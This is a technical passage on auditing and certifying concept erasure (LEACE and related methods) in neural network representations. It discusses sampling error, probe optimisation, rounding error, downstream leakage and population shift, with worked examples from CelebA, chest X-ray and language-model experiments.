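More data tightens the bounds. The certificates were tighter for a census dataset covering the whole United States than for one covering only California. Jovanović and colleagues also repeated the Californian records up to 32 times to simulate larger samples, and the certified gap shrank considerably. They note that the smaller gaps don't apply to the original data, because copies add no new information about the population.

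Jovanović and colleagues object to certificates that cover only some classifiers, such as kernel models. A data producer can't control what users train, and the certificate doesn't limit the unfairness of models outside the family. This objection is strong for a public release but weaker when the producer knows what will use the representation, for example when only the later layers of a particular model will.

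Covering every classifier requires a coarse representation. When Jovanović and colleagues chose the cells by ordinary k-means clustering, which ignores fairness, the measured gaps and the certificates were both much worse than with their trees, using between 2 and 500 clusters. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a related method that guarantees perfect erasure when the representation takes finitely many values and the data holder knows their distribution, which may be hard to estimate from little data. If a model must go on using a vector of 768 numbers, replacing it with one of a few hundred fixed vectors would remove most of its content, while an affine eraser with a linear certificate can leave 767 dimensions in place.

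## Testing an eraser on new data and checking the computation

LEACE makes the class means equal on the sample used to fit it, so probing the same sample afterwards only tests the arithmetic. He et al. did this with CelebA face photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models, and their linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time. An eraser fitted on a hundred photographs would have passed the same test. But when they trained linear probes on photographs of a second group of people and tested them on a third, the average AUROC was between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, so the probes could still recover some information about the erased attributes.

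Ravfogel and colleagues left open what guardedness on a finite dataset guarantees on new data, and later work has answered this only in part. The sampling bounds of the previous section hold for any eraser that doesn't depend on the sample, and He and colleagues estimate how much of the concept a fitted eraser typically leaves. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the error rate of the best possible discriminator to bound how much of the concept remains in an image generator. Nobody can measure that error rate, because any trained discriminator may be worse than the best one.

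### How much a fitted eraser leaves behind

The estimate is easiest to derive for two classes that follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. We can rotate and rescale the coordinates so that, within each class, they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This doesn't affect linear probes with unlimited weights. The derivation then takes three steps.

1. Let δ be the vector from one true class mean to the other. The fitting sample has n₀ examples of class 0 and n₁ of class 1, and its class means differ by δ̂ = δ + ξ, where ξ is the sampling error. The average of n examples has variance 1/n in each coordinate, so each coordinate of ξ has variance 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.
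2. The eraser deletes the direction of δ̂. Since δ = δ̂ − ξ, the part of the true gap that survives is −ξ without its component along δ̂.
3. Deleting one direction leaves d − 1 others, so the squared length of the remaining gap is about (d − 1)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

The leftover gap does not depend on the size of the original gap, as long as the original was large compared with the sampling error. If it was small, the formula overstates the leftover, because removing a direction from a vector never makes the vector longer.

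The best linear classifier for two equally common classes a distance D apart is right with probability Φ(D/2), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. For a representation of 512 numbers, this gives:

| Fitting examples per class | Remaining gap D | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 59% | 0.026 nats |
| 50,000 | 0.14 | 53% | 0.0026 nats |
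| 500,000 | 0.045 | 51% | 0.0003 nats |

For a small gap, the usable information is about p₀p₁D²/2 nats, where p₀ and p₁ are the class shares. Substituting the formula for D² cancels the shares and gives (d − 1)/(2n), where n is the total number of fitting examples. Reducing the leftover information to 0.005 nats, the information in a rule with 55% accuracy, takes about 51,000 examples for 512 coordinates. The largest representation in the language-model experiments of Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar has 5,376 coordinates and would need about 540,000 examples, but they had 7,200.

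Mean projection and SPLINCE delete the same estimated direction as LEACE, so the best linear classifier can recover the same remaining information about the concept after any of them. In He and colleagues' chest X-ray data, the performance of retrained linear models on new patients differed by at most 0.003 between SPLINCE and LEACE.

### Leftovers in published audits

The formula roughly matches what He and colleagues found on CelebA. Their splits left about 93,000 images for fitting each eraser, and the representations had 768 coordinates. With these values, the best possible linear attacker would have an AUROC of 0.55 for an attribute that half of the images share, and 0.56 for one that a fifth share. He and colleagues point out that a real attacker does worse because it has to estimate the leftover direction from its own data. Their attacker had a quarter as many images as the eraser,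 so by a rough calculation its estimate would capture about 45% of the leftover separation, for an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.53. The measured averages of 0.538 to 0.554 are between this estimate and the best possible attacker's AUROC, so sampling error could explain most of the linear leakage. It can't explain the 0.863 to 0.903 that small neural networks reached on the same data, since those networks also use nonlinear patterns.

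In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, Sharma and Khattar (2026) erased the difference between pairs of image classes, such as cats and dogs, from representations of 512 numbers. On held-out images, a linear classifier was still right 58.5% to 59.8% of the time. If they fitted the eraser on 4,000 examples, as in their main experiments, the formula allows accuracy of up to 64%.

The formula is much too pessimistic when one class is rare. Among the X-rays without a collapsed lung, only about 100 images with a chest tube were available for fitting. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.98 on AUROC in this group, but a logistic attacker reached 0.651 after the eraser of He and colleagues, which equalises the means within each diagnosis. The original gap between the means limits the gap that can remain after erasure, and the attacker had even fewer images with a tube to learn from.

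A hospital that releases one fixed file can avoid the sampling error by fitting the eraser on the file itself. When He et al. tried this, the attacker's AUROC fell from 0.651 to 0.502 among patients without a collapsed lung and from 0.594 to 0.483 among patients with one. Fitting on the file doesn't help when the eraser has to handle inputs that don't exist yet, as it does inside a language model.

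Testing on new data also proves little if the probe was trained on the same sample used to fit the eraser. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* reports that a linear probe's R², the share of variance it explains, was 0.903 before erasure and about −0.000025 after. The study had 54,204 galaxies for training and 13,551 for testing. If the probe and the eraser both used the training galaxies, the covariance between the probe's inputs and its target was zero, so all the probe's weights were zero and it predicted the training average for every new galaxy. Its R² would then be just below zero no matter how much of the concept the eraser had left. By the reasoning above, a probe trained on a large independent sample could explain about 768/54,204, or 1.4%, of the variance.

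### The procedure

1. Before looking at the data for the certificate, write down the probe family, the limit on the weights, the loss, the tolerance and the confidence level.
2. Divide the data into a fitting split and a certification split. Put everything from one person, patient or document into the same split.
3. Fit the eraser on the fitting split.
4. Freeze the eraser and apply it to the certification split.
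5. Find the lowest loss that the family reaches on the certification split, or measure the gap between the class means, and add the margin from the previous section.
6. Report the observed gain, the margin, the sample size and the confidence level, and release this exact eraser.

Refitting the eraser on all the data after it has passed probably improves it, but the refitted eraser is a different map, so the certificate doesn't cover it. If the eraser fails and is then adjusted, the same split no longer provides fresh data for testing it.

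Suppose we have 1.1 million examples with 768 coordinates, equally common classes, vectors of length at most 1 and weights of length at most 10. If 100,000 examples are used to fit the eraser and the other million to certify it, the leftover is about 0.0038 nats, the best probe's chance gain on the certification split is about 0.0004 and the margin is 0.0122. These add up to a certificate of about 0.016 nats, compared with 0.018 for two equal halves. The certification split should usually be the larger one, because the leftover is inversely proportional to the size of the fitting split, while the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the size of the certification split.

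He et al. use a different kind of margin. They shuffled the sensitive labels in the attacker's training data, retrained the attacker, and took the AUROC that only 2.5% of these runs exceeded, which was 0.523 on CelebA and 0.578 on the X-rays. Any result below that level could be luck. This is a good way to judge whether an attacker found something, but it measures the noise of one attacker and doesn't limit what other probes could recover.

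### Checking that the probe is the best in its family

An optimiser may stop before it reaches the lowest loss on the sample, which makes the certificate too optimistic. For linear and kernel probes, the log loss is a convex function of the weights and so lies above all of its tangents. Suppose the optimiser stops at weights w, where the sample loss is L̂(w) and its gradient is G. Then every probe with weights of length at most B has a sample loss of at least

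L̂(w) − G·w − B‖G‖.

The auditor uses this lower bound in the certificate in place of the minimum loss. It is at most 2B‖G‖ below L̂(w). With B = 10, a gradient of length 0.001 can put the bound up to 0.02 nats below L̂(w), which is more than the 0.012 margin for a million examples. He and colleagues ran their logistic regressions to a gradient tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, which makes the difference negligible. If the training objective includes a penalty on large weights, as theirs did, the auditor has to use the gradient of the log loss alone, which isn't zero at the penalised optimum.

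At the best constant probe, which needs no training, the formula reduces to the class-mean bound of the previous section.

Neural probes have no such check, because their loss isn't convex and the gradient can be zero at a poor solution. In principle, the class-mean argument extends to a network with one hidden layer if the absolute values of its output weights add up to at most B. The class averages of its score then differ by at most B times the largest difference that any single hidden unit could produce. But finding the unit with the largest difference is also a non-convex problem, and in hundreds of dimensions nobody can be sure of having found it.

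Researchers try many probes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* chose a five-layer network as the strongest in a search, then added a four-layer network with three random restarts, a support vector machine with seven settings and a nearest-neighbour classifier with two settings. The nearest-neighbour classifier found the most leakage in one set of tweets but was the weakest of the three added probes on another, at 62.4% against 64.1% for the four-layer network.

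Choosing between probes can also go wrong. He and colleagues normally report whichever of two attackers, a logistic regression or a neural network, does better on validation data. In the X-ray data, the validation sets had too few images of some kinds to compare the attackers within each diagnosis, so a fallback rule sometimes picked the weaker one. For one image model, the chosen attackers had an AUROC of 0.648 within diagnoses, while the neural network alone had 0.731. Accuracy that rises after an eraser removes more directions is another sign of a badly trained probe. This happened with Gemma 3 12B in the experiments of Avitan and colleagues.

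### Rounding error

Single precision stores about 7 significant digits and double precision about 16. Sharma and Khattar fitted LEACE in single precision and probed the result in two ways. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent was right about 51% of the time, so the erasure seemed to have worked. A closed-form ridge regression, which solves for the weights directly, was right 83% to 96% of the time on the same representations. When they did both the fitting and the probing in double precision, the accuracy of ridge regression also fell to about 51%.

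The eraser should leave no variation along the deleted direction, but rounding leaves a faint trace of the class there. Almost nothing else varies in that direction, so a probe with an enormous weight can read the trace. Gradient descent takes a very long time to build up such a weight, but a closed-form solver finds it at once. Coarser formats than single precision also gave about 51%, which Sharma and Khattar attribute to rounding that scrambles the trace. They changed the precision of the eraser and the probe together, so their results don't separate the two effects.

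Such a tiny gap matters only if the probe's weights are unlimited or very large. For unlimited weights, Sharma and Khattar recommend fitting the eraser in double precision and auditing it with a closed-form probe. If the recipient doesn't need the original coordinates, the data holder can also express the erased vectors in d − 1 coordinates, which discards the deleted direction and the trace left in it. Either way, the audit should use the released file, because saving the vectors in lower precision changes them again.

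### Choices made after seeing the data

If an auditor publishes results for only the most favourable of several probe families, kernel widths, weight limits or rescalings, those results still look normal. A reader can detect this only from a plan written in advance and a full count of what the auditor tried.

He and colleagues did their exploratory work on 20% of the people in CelebA and kept the other 80% sealed until their main experiment. They froze a plan with the data splits, attackers, hypotheses and decision rules. The X-ray dataset had no sealed part, and they disclose that earlier runs on the same images had suggested one of the hypotheses they later tested.

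### Many layers and concepts

Erasing 10 concepts from each of 32 layers requires 320 certificates. If each may fail with probability 5%, up to 16 of them could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident that all of them hold, the auditor allows each a failure probability of 0.05/320, or about 0.00016. This raises the margin for a million examples from 0.012 to 0.021 nats, and keeping it at 0.012 would take 2.9 times as many examples.

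For yes-or-no hypotheses, He and colleagues use Holm's method, a slightly less strict correction. When they tested the claim that their eraser hurt task performance less than LEACE did on CelebA, the p-values for the four image models were between 0.014 and 0.039. After correction for twelve tests, the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, and they report that the claim failed.

Editing an early layer changes the activations in every later one, so Belrose and colleagues fit their erasers in order, passing the edited activations of each layer on to the next. An auditor has to pass edited activations forward in the same way on the certification split, because a certificate for layer 20 of the unedited model doesn't apply to a model with edits in layers 1 to 19.

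### Examples that are not independent

The margins assume independent examples, but the words in a document share a topic, an author and a style. For their language-model experiments, Belrose and colleagues fitted the erasers on one slice of 2²² tokens (about 4.2 million words or parts of words) and evaluated them on another. If the tokens in a slice were independent, the margin for weights of length at most 10 would be 0.006 nats. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, a slice contains only about 4,200 of them, and the margin is 0.19 nats when each document's average loss counts as one observation.

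The larger figure is safe, though it may be too cautious because tokens in the same document differ. Using the smaller figure requires evidence about how strongly those tokens are related. Sampling a few tokens from each of many documents gives a much better margin for the same amount of computation.

Dependence between examples also undermines the split. If an auditor assigns tokens to splits at random, tokens from the same document end up on both sides, and the eraser appears to leave less of the concept behind than it would on new documents. One sign of this is that the gap between class means grows when the auditor splits by document instead. CelebA has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, about 20 each, so He and colleagues split it by person. To measure uncertainty, they resampled whole people or patients rather than single images.

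### Noisy labels and proxies

Suppose two classes are equally common and a share η of the labels is wrong, with errors unrelated to the representation. Each labelled class then contains a share η of the other class, so the gap between the labelled class means is (1 − 2η) times the true gap. The measured gap is therefore too small unless the true gap is zero. With 10% wrong labels, the auditor has to multiply the class-mean bound, including its margin, by 1.25 to bound the true gap.

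Labeling errors in real data often depend on the representation. Belrose and colleagues used text without part-of-speech labels, so they generated the labels with an automatic tagger, which tends to make mistakes on unusual sentences. A certificate fitted to such labels applies to the tagger's output, not to the true parts of speech.

A certificate for a proxy label can be correct even though the concept itself remains recoverable. Suppose Z is the concept to be hidden, its two values are equally common, and the available label agrees with it 90% of the time in each class. When Z = 1, let X be 1/9 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong. When Z = 0, let X be the negatives of these values. Among examples labelled 1, nine in ten have X = 1/9 and the rest have X = −1, so the mean of X is zero. By symmetry, the mean is also zero among examples labelled 0. No linear probe can recover the label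 from X, but the sign of X always gives the true concept.

An auditor can look for label errors by having experts relabel a random part of the certification split and measuring the gap again. He and colleagues avoided the common public chest X-ray collections partly because their labels come from radiology reports, and chose one in which experts had outlined the chest tubes directly on the images.

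## What the certificate does not cover downstream

A certificate covers the probes in its family when they read the representation X itself. Downstream uses often rely on something computed from X instead, such as a classifier's decision or the next layer of a network. Under the data processing inequality, no such computation t can increase mutual information with the concept. Any predictor that reads t(X) can be turned into one that reads X by applying t first. The family of all predictors contains that combination, so its lowest loss on X is never above its lowest loss on t(X).

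A certificate for a restricted family applies to a probe on the output of a later computation only if that probe, written as a function of X, belongs to the family. A linear probe on an affine function of X is a linear probe on X, so a linear certificate still applies after any affine map, although the limit on the weights may change. A linear probe on the products of X's coordinates is a quadratic probe on X, so it needs a quadratic certificate.

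### Yes-or-no classifiers

People who erase a concept with a linear method often train a linear classifier for another task afterwards and expect its decisions to be free of the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues proved a version of this for two-class tasks, using the discretised logistic family described earlier, whose members act as thresholds.

Suppose the classifier outputs Ŷ = 1 when θ·x + φ is positive and Ŷ = 0 otherwise. A discretised probe whose only input is Ŷ can output a constant, Ŷ or the opposite of Ŷ. A discretised probe on x can produce the same outputs by using zero weights, θ and φ, or −θ and −φ, respectively. The lowest loss on Ŷ therefore can't be below the lowest loss on x. If the representation is ε-guarded over this family, so is the classifier's output.

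LEACE equalises class means, but the discretised family consists of thresholds, so LEACE doesn't establish that premise. In the 90% example the class means are equal, yet the sign of X, a yes-or-no decision, usually gives the label. The theorem guarantees only that this decision reveals no more about the label than the best threshold on X.

### Classifiers with more classes

A classifier with several classes computes one linear score per class and picks the highest. The boundary between any two classes is linear, but several of these boundaries together define each class's region, so a single linear probe can't pick out that region.

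Ravfogel and colleagues show the consequence with four clusters, one in each quadrant. In our version, the concept Z is the sign of x₁x₂, and the linear usable information about Z is zero. Their classifier has four classes with weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), where α > 0.

| Point | Z | Scores of classes 1 to 4 | Class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +1 | 2α, 0, −2α, 0 | 1 |
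| (−1, +1) | −1 | 0, 2α, 0, −2α | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | −2α, 0, 2α, 0 | 3 |
| (+1, −1) | −1 | 0, −2α, 0, 2α | 4 |

The scores are linear in x, so each averages zero for both values of Z, and a linear probe on the scores recovers nothing. The chosen class is the quadrant, which determines Z exactly, since Z is +1 for classes 1 and 3 and −1 for the others. A logistic probe on the one-hot chosen class can therefore bring its loss toward zero by putting increasingly large positive weights on classes 1 and 3 and increasingly large negative weights on the others. The class probabilities already leak Z. At α = 1, the probabilities of classes 1 and 3 add up to 0.79 when Z = +1 and 0.21 when Z = −1.

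A classifier with only three classes, such as "positive", "neutral" and "negative", could reveal the concept completely on these points. If the scores for those classes are α(x₁ + x₂ − 1), 0 and −α(x₁ + x₂ + 1), the classifier labels (+1, +1) positive, (−1, −1) negative and both Z = −1 points neutral.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose several hyperplanes through the origin cut the space into regions, and all the points in a region have the same value of Z. Then some classifier with one class per region reveals a balanced concept to within any margin of the full bit. To build it, give each hyperplane a perpendicular vector θ_k. The weight vector for a region is α times the sum of these vectors, each with a plus sign if the region lies on its positive side and a minus sign otherwise. For a point x in its own region, the correct class beats any other by 2α|θ_k·x| for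 every hyperplane k that separates the two regions. As α grows, the probability of the correct class tends to 1. (The published proof states that the ratio between the two probabilities tends to 1, but that ratio grows without limit. The conclusion is unaffected.)

Real data need not fall into regions like these, so Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on BERT representations of biographies. After they erased gender with RLACE, logistic probes for gender did at most 2% better than always guessing the majority. For each of 15 random pairs of professions, they then trained two kinds of classifier on the edited representations. Ordinary profession classifiers revealed very little about gender through their decisions on held-out biographies. Classifiers trained together with a gender probe to reveal as much about gender as possible leaked more, though less than the unedited representations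 did. Some leakage was to be expected because RLACE's solution did not generalise perfectly to new data.

The deliberate attack succeeded with more classes. Ravfogel and colleagues tried classifiers with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 classes, and 4 to 8 were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. These classifiers were built only to leak gender, and the researchers caution that ordinary ones would not necessarily reveal the same information. The result is a serious problem for a public release, where an attacker can train any classifier. It also gives a data holder who controls the downstream classifier a reason to test that classifier's decisions directly.

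### Later layers of a network

A neural network's own layers apply nonlinear steps, even without an attacker. In the four-cluster example, a single hidden unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) averages 1 when Z = +1 and 0 when Z = −1, so the class means differ again after one layer. Adding the output of a second unit, max(0, −x₁ − x₂), fully recovers Z, because the sum is 2 for Z = +1 and 0 for Z = −1. Similarly, one attention sub-layer in the astronomy model described earlier restored most of what LEACE had removed.

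In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues therefore erase the concept at every layer, from first to last, and call this concept scrubbing.

1. Compute the activations that enter the first layer for all the fitting text.
2. Fit LEACE on these activations and the concept labels, and apply the edit.
3. Run the layer on the edited activations to obtain the inputs of the next layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining layer.

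Fitting all the erasers at once on the unedited model would be simpler, but it may leave part of the concept in place, because edits to early layers can change the class means in later ones. Fitting them in order, layer by layer, requires either storing the activations between steps, which took Belrose and colleagues up to 500 gigabytes, or recomputing them, which takes time that grows with the square of the number of layers.

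A 2023 paper used scrubbing to measure how much language models depend on parts of speech. The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte of text. The control removed the same number of random directions at every layer and drew new ones for each batch. SAL, the spectral method described earlier, also equalises the class means but makes a larger edit. The last row gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

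| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

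Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that SAL would have exaggerated this reliance because it damages other features. The same worry applies to LEACE in three of the Pythia models, which performed worse after erasure than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only its grammar should still assign higher probabilities to common words. Some of the increase in loss probably comes from activations unlike any that the later layers received in training.

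The control is also weaker than it looks, because removing the same number of directions can change the representations by different amounts. A random 20-dimensional subspace in LLaMA 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, holds about 0.5% of the variance on average. The part-of-speech directions probably hold much more. The control does rule out the explanation that losing any 20 or so dimensions ruins the model.

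After scrubbing, no linear probe can recover the concept from the input of any layer on the text used for fitting. Each layer can still compute with any nonlinear traces of the concept that remain, and the procedure doesn't edit the last layer's output.

### Leakage within a task class

A certificate about X alone, however large its probe family, doesn't cover a reader who also has other information. He et al. give an example in which a task label W and a concept Z are independent coin flips and the representation records only whether they differ. The four clusters show the same pattern if W is the sign of x₁ and the data holder releases only x₂. The released number is independent of Z, so no probe can recover Z from it and the strongest possible certificate holds, but anyone who knows W can multiply it by x₂ to obtain Z.

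In the chest X-ray release, the recipient may well know W, since it is the diagnosis that the data are meant to support. He and colleagues therefore separate what the diagnosis indicates about chest tubes from what the representation adds. The diagnosis is so strongly associated with chest tubes that ranking patients by it alone gives an AUROC of 0.886. They measure what the representation adds by the AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis.

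The dataset contains 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, of which 3,196 show a collapsed lung and 1,423 a chest tube. He and colleagues computed representations with RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays, and fitted the erasers on different patients from the attackers. The table compares LEACE with their own within-diagnosis eraser. All figures are AUROCs on held-out patients.

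| | Unedited | LEACE | Eraser fitted within diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

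A common audit compares the attacker's overall AUROC with the diagnosis-only figure. LEACE passes, because 0.804 is below 0.886, but the attacker still reaches 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. The audit misses this because the overall AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with a tube and one without, and only about a fifth of those pairs share a diagnosis. The overall AUROC also makes the within-diagnosis eraser look leakier than LEACE, although the two leak about equally within diagnoses and LEACE reduces the linear classifier's performance four times as much.

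Fitting the eraser on a limited sample causes only some of the linear leakage. He et al. also fitted LEACE on the released file itself, which made the overall gap exactly zero. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still reached 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. The within-diagnosis eraser, fitted in the same way, reduced both figures to about chance. This fits their proof that guarding overall conflicts with guarding within each task class.

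Subtracting a component fitted to the sensitive attribute did worse than no edit, raising the small network's AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the image model. Oracle LEACE has the same weakness.

The 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA photographs gave similar results. After LEACE, the best attacker's AUROC within task classes averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 for the four image models. The attacker kept 91.5% to 97.3% of its earlier advantage over chance. Most of this leakage was nonlinear. For CLIP, one of the four models, a linear attacker who knew the task label reached only 0.579, or 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

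*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* reports results for stronger probes on four other datasets: photographs of birds (the concept is a land or water background), biographies of surgeons and nurses (gender), tweets (dialect) and online comments (whether they mention gender or sexual orientation). The paper measures leakage as twice the balanced accuracy minus one, as a percentage, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect recovery. It compares erasers whose overall linear leakage is below 10. In the table, "Separated, then LEACE" means that a trained transformation first reduced the overlap between task and concept.

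| Probe and data | Unedited | LEACE | Separated, then LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, within a task class: birds | 85.7 | 72.4 | 60.8 |
| Linear, within a task class: biographies | 98.6 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Linear, within a task class: tweets | 61.8 | 38.1 | 30.4 |
| Linear, within a task class: comments | 51.9 | 33.4 | 10.2 |
| Small network, overall: birds | 79.8 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Small network, overall: biographies | 98.9 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
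| Small network, overall: tweets | 56.0 | 55.1 | 56.5 |
| Small network, overall: comments | 42.8 | 36.0 | 37.8 |

For the biographies, a leakage of 95.1 means that a linear probe given the profession identifies gender with a balanced accuracy of nearly 98%. Separating task and concept beforehand reduced the within-class leakage on three datasets, most of all on the comments, but it didn't reduce how much of the concept the small network recovered. The paper therefore claims better task performance at equal linear leakage and doesn't claim to remove the concept completely.

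### Improvement without new information

A probe can also read the representation together with other signals, and it may perform better even if those signals add no new information. For example, some image classifiers contain routing signals, numbers that record how an image passes through the network. Probes that read these signals along with the classifier's confidence often predict its mistakes better than probes that read the confidence alone. This improvement does not by itself show that routing carries information that the confidence lacks.

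Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) prove in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* that a probe's improvement doesn't imply that its input has gained information. In their example, a number O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A label is 1 with probability 0.73 when O is −1 or 1, and with probability 0.5 when O is 0. By symmetry, O averages zero for both labels, so a logistic probe on O gains nothing. Giving the probe O² as a second input yields 0.0257 nats, which is all the information O has about the label. O² adds no information because it is a function of O. A quadratic probe on O would gain nothing from the second input because it already uses O².

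A linear certificate for O doesn't cover a release that contains both O and O², even though the recipient could have computed O² from O. The gain from adding a signal therefore depends on the probe family as well as on the signal.

Badly trained probes can produce the same illusion. Liang and colleagues took real confidence and routing signals from six image classifiers and replaced the labels with random draws that depended only on confidence, so routing could add no information. A small neural network still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 tests, while a linear probe showed none. The linear family contained the true rule, so the missing square was not the cause here.

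The false gains arose because the software kept the version of each network with the best validation accuracy, but the comparison used log loss. The network without routing signals tended to stop too early, with a loss 0.0264 nats above that of the true rule, and routing seemed to help because this baseline was poor. When Liang and colleagues chose the version with the lowest log loss from the same training runs, false gains fell from 50 in 120 to none. Replacing the routing signals with independent random noise also produced false gains.

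The repair made the comparison reliable but insensitive, and it missed an implanted signal of about 0.005 nats in all 40 trials. A permutation test that compared the real signals with reshuffled ones, drawn to match their relationship to the confidence, found it in 21 of them. Each trained probe gives a lower bound on usable information, but the difference between two lower bounds doesn't bound the difference in usable information.

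### Other populations

A statistical certificate applies to the population from which the auditor drew the certification split. Linear guardedness is especially sensitive to changes in the association between task and concept, because LEACE can make the overall means equal while leaving differences within the task classes that cancel out.

In the X-ray example, the cancellation can fail at another hospital. As calculated earlier, patients with a tube score on average 0.77·D below others with the same diagnosis, where D is the distance between the two diagnoses in a guarded score. The overall averages are equal only because collapsed lungs are so much more common among patients with a tube. Suppose a second hospital uses the same eraser and its patients have the same average scores for each combination of diagnosis and tube. If 60% of its patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, instead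 of 88%, the overall averages differ by 0.28·D. If collapsed lungs are equally common with and without a tube, the averages differ by 0.77·D. In either case, a linear probe trained at that hospital can use the difference.

The bird photographs changed in this way, with 95% of the birds on the matching background in the training set but only half in the test set. The low overall leakage measured for LEACE can't reveal the problem, because the paper trained its concept probe on the training photographs, where the eraser had made the class means equal. After LEACE, the task classifier's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background fell from 56.5% to 13.7%, while its overall accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 85.7%.

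A small change in the population can also raise the bound well above a tight certificate. Suppose two classes are equally common, all vectors have length at most 1, and a new kind of record replaces 1% of each class. Each class mean can then move by up to 0.02, and the gap between the means can grow by up to 0.04. For weights of length at most 10, this adds up to 0.1 nats to the class-mean bound, about six times the certificate of 0.016 nats in the previous section. This is the worst case, and most changes would do less. An auditor would need labelled data from the new population to tell how much less, and with that data it is simpler to measure the gap again and issue a new certificate.

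The certificate also covers only the representations the model computes with its weights at the time of certification, and any later change to those weights can change the representations.
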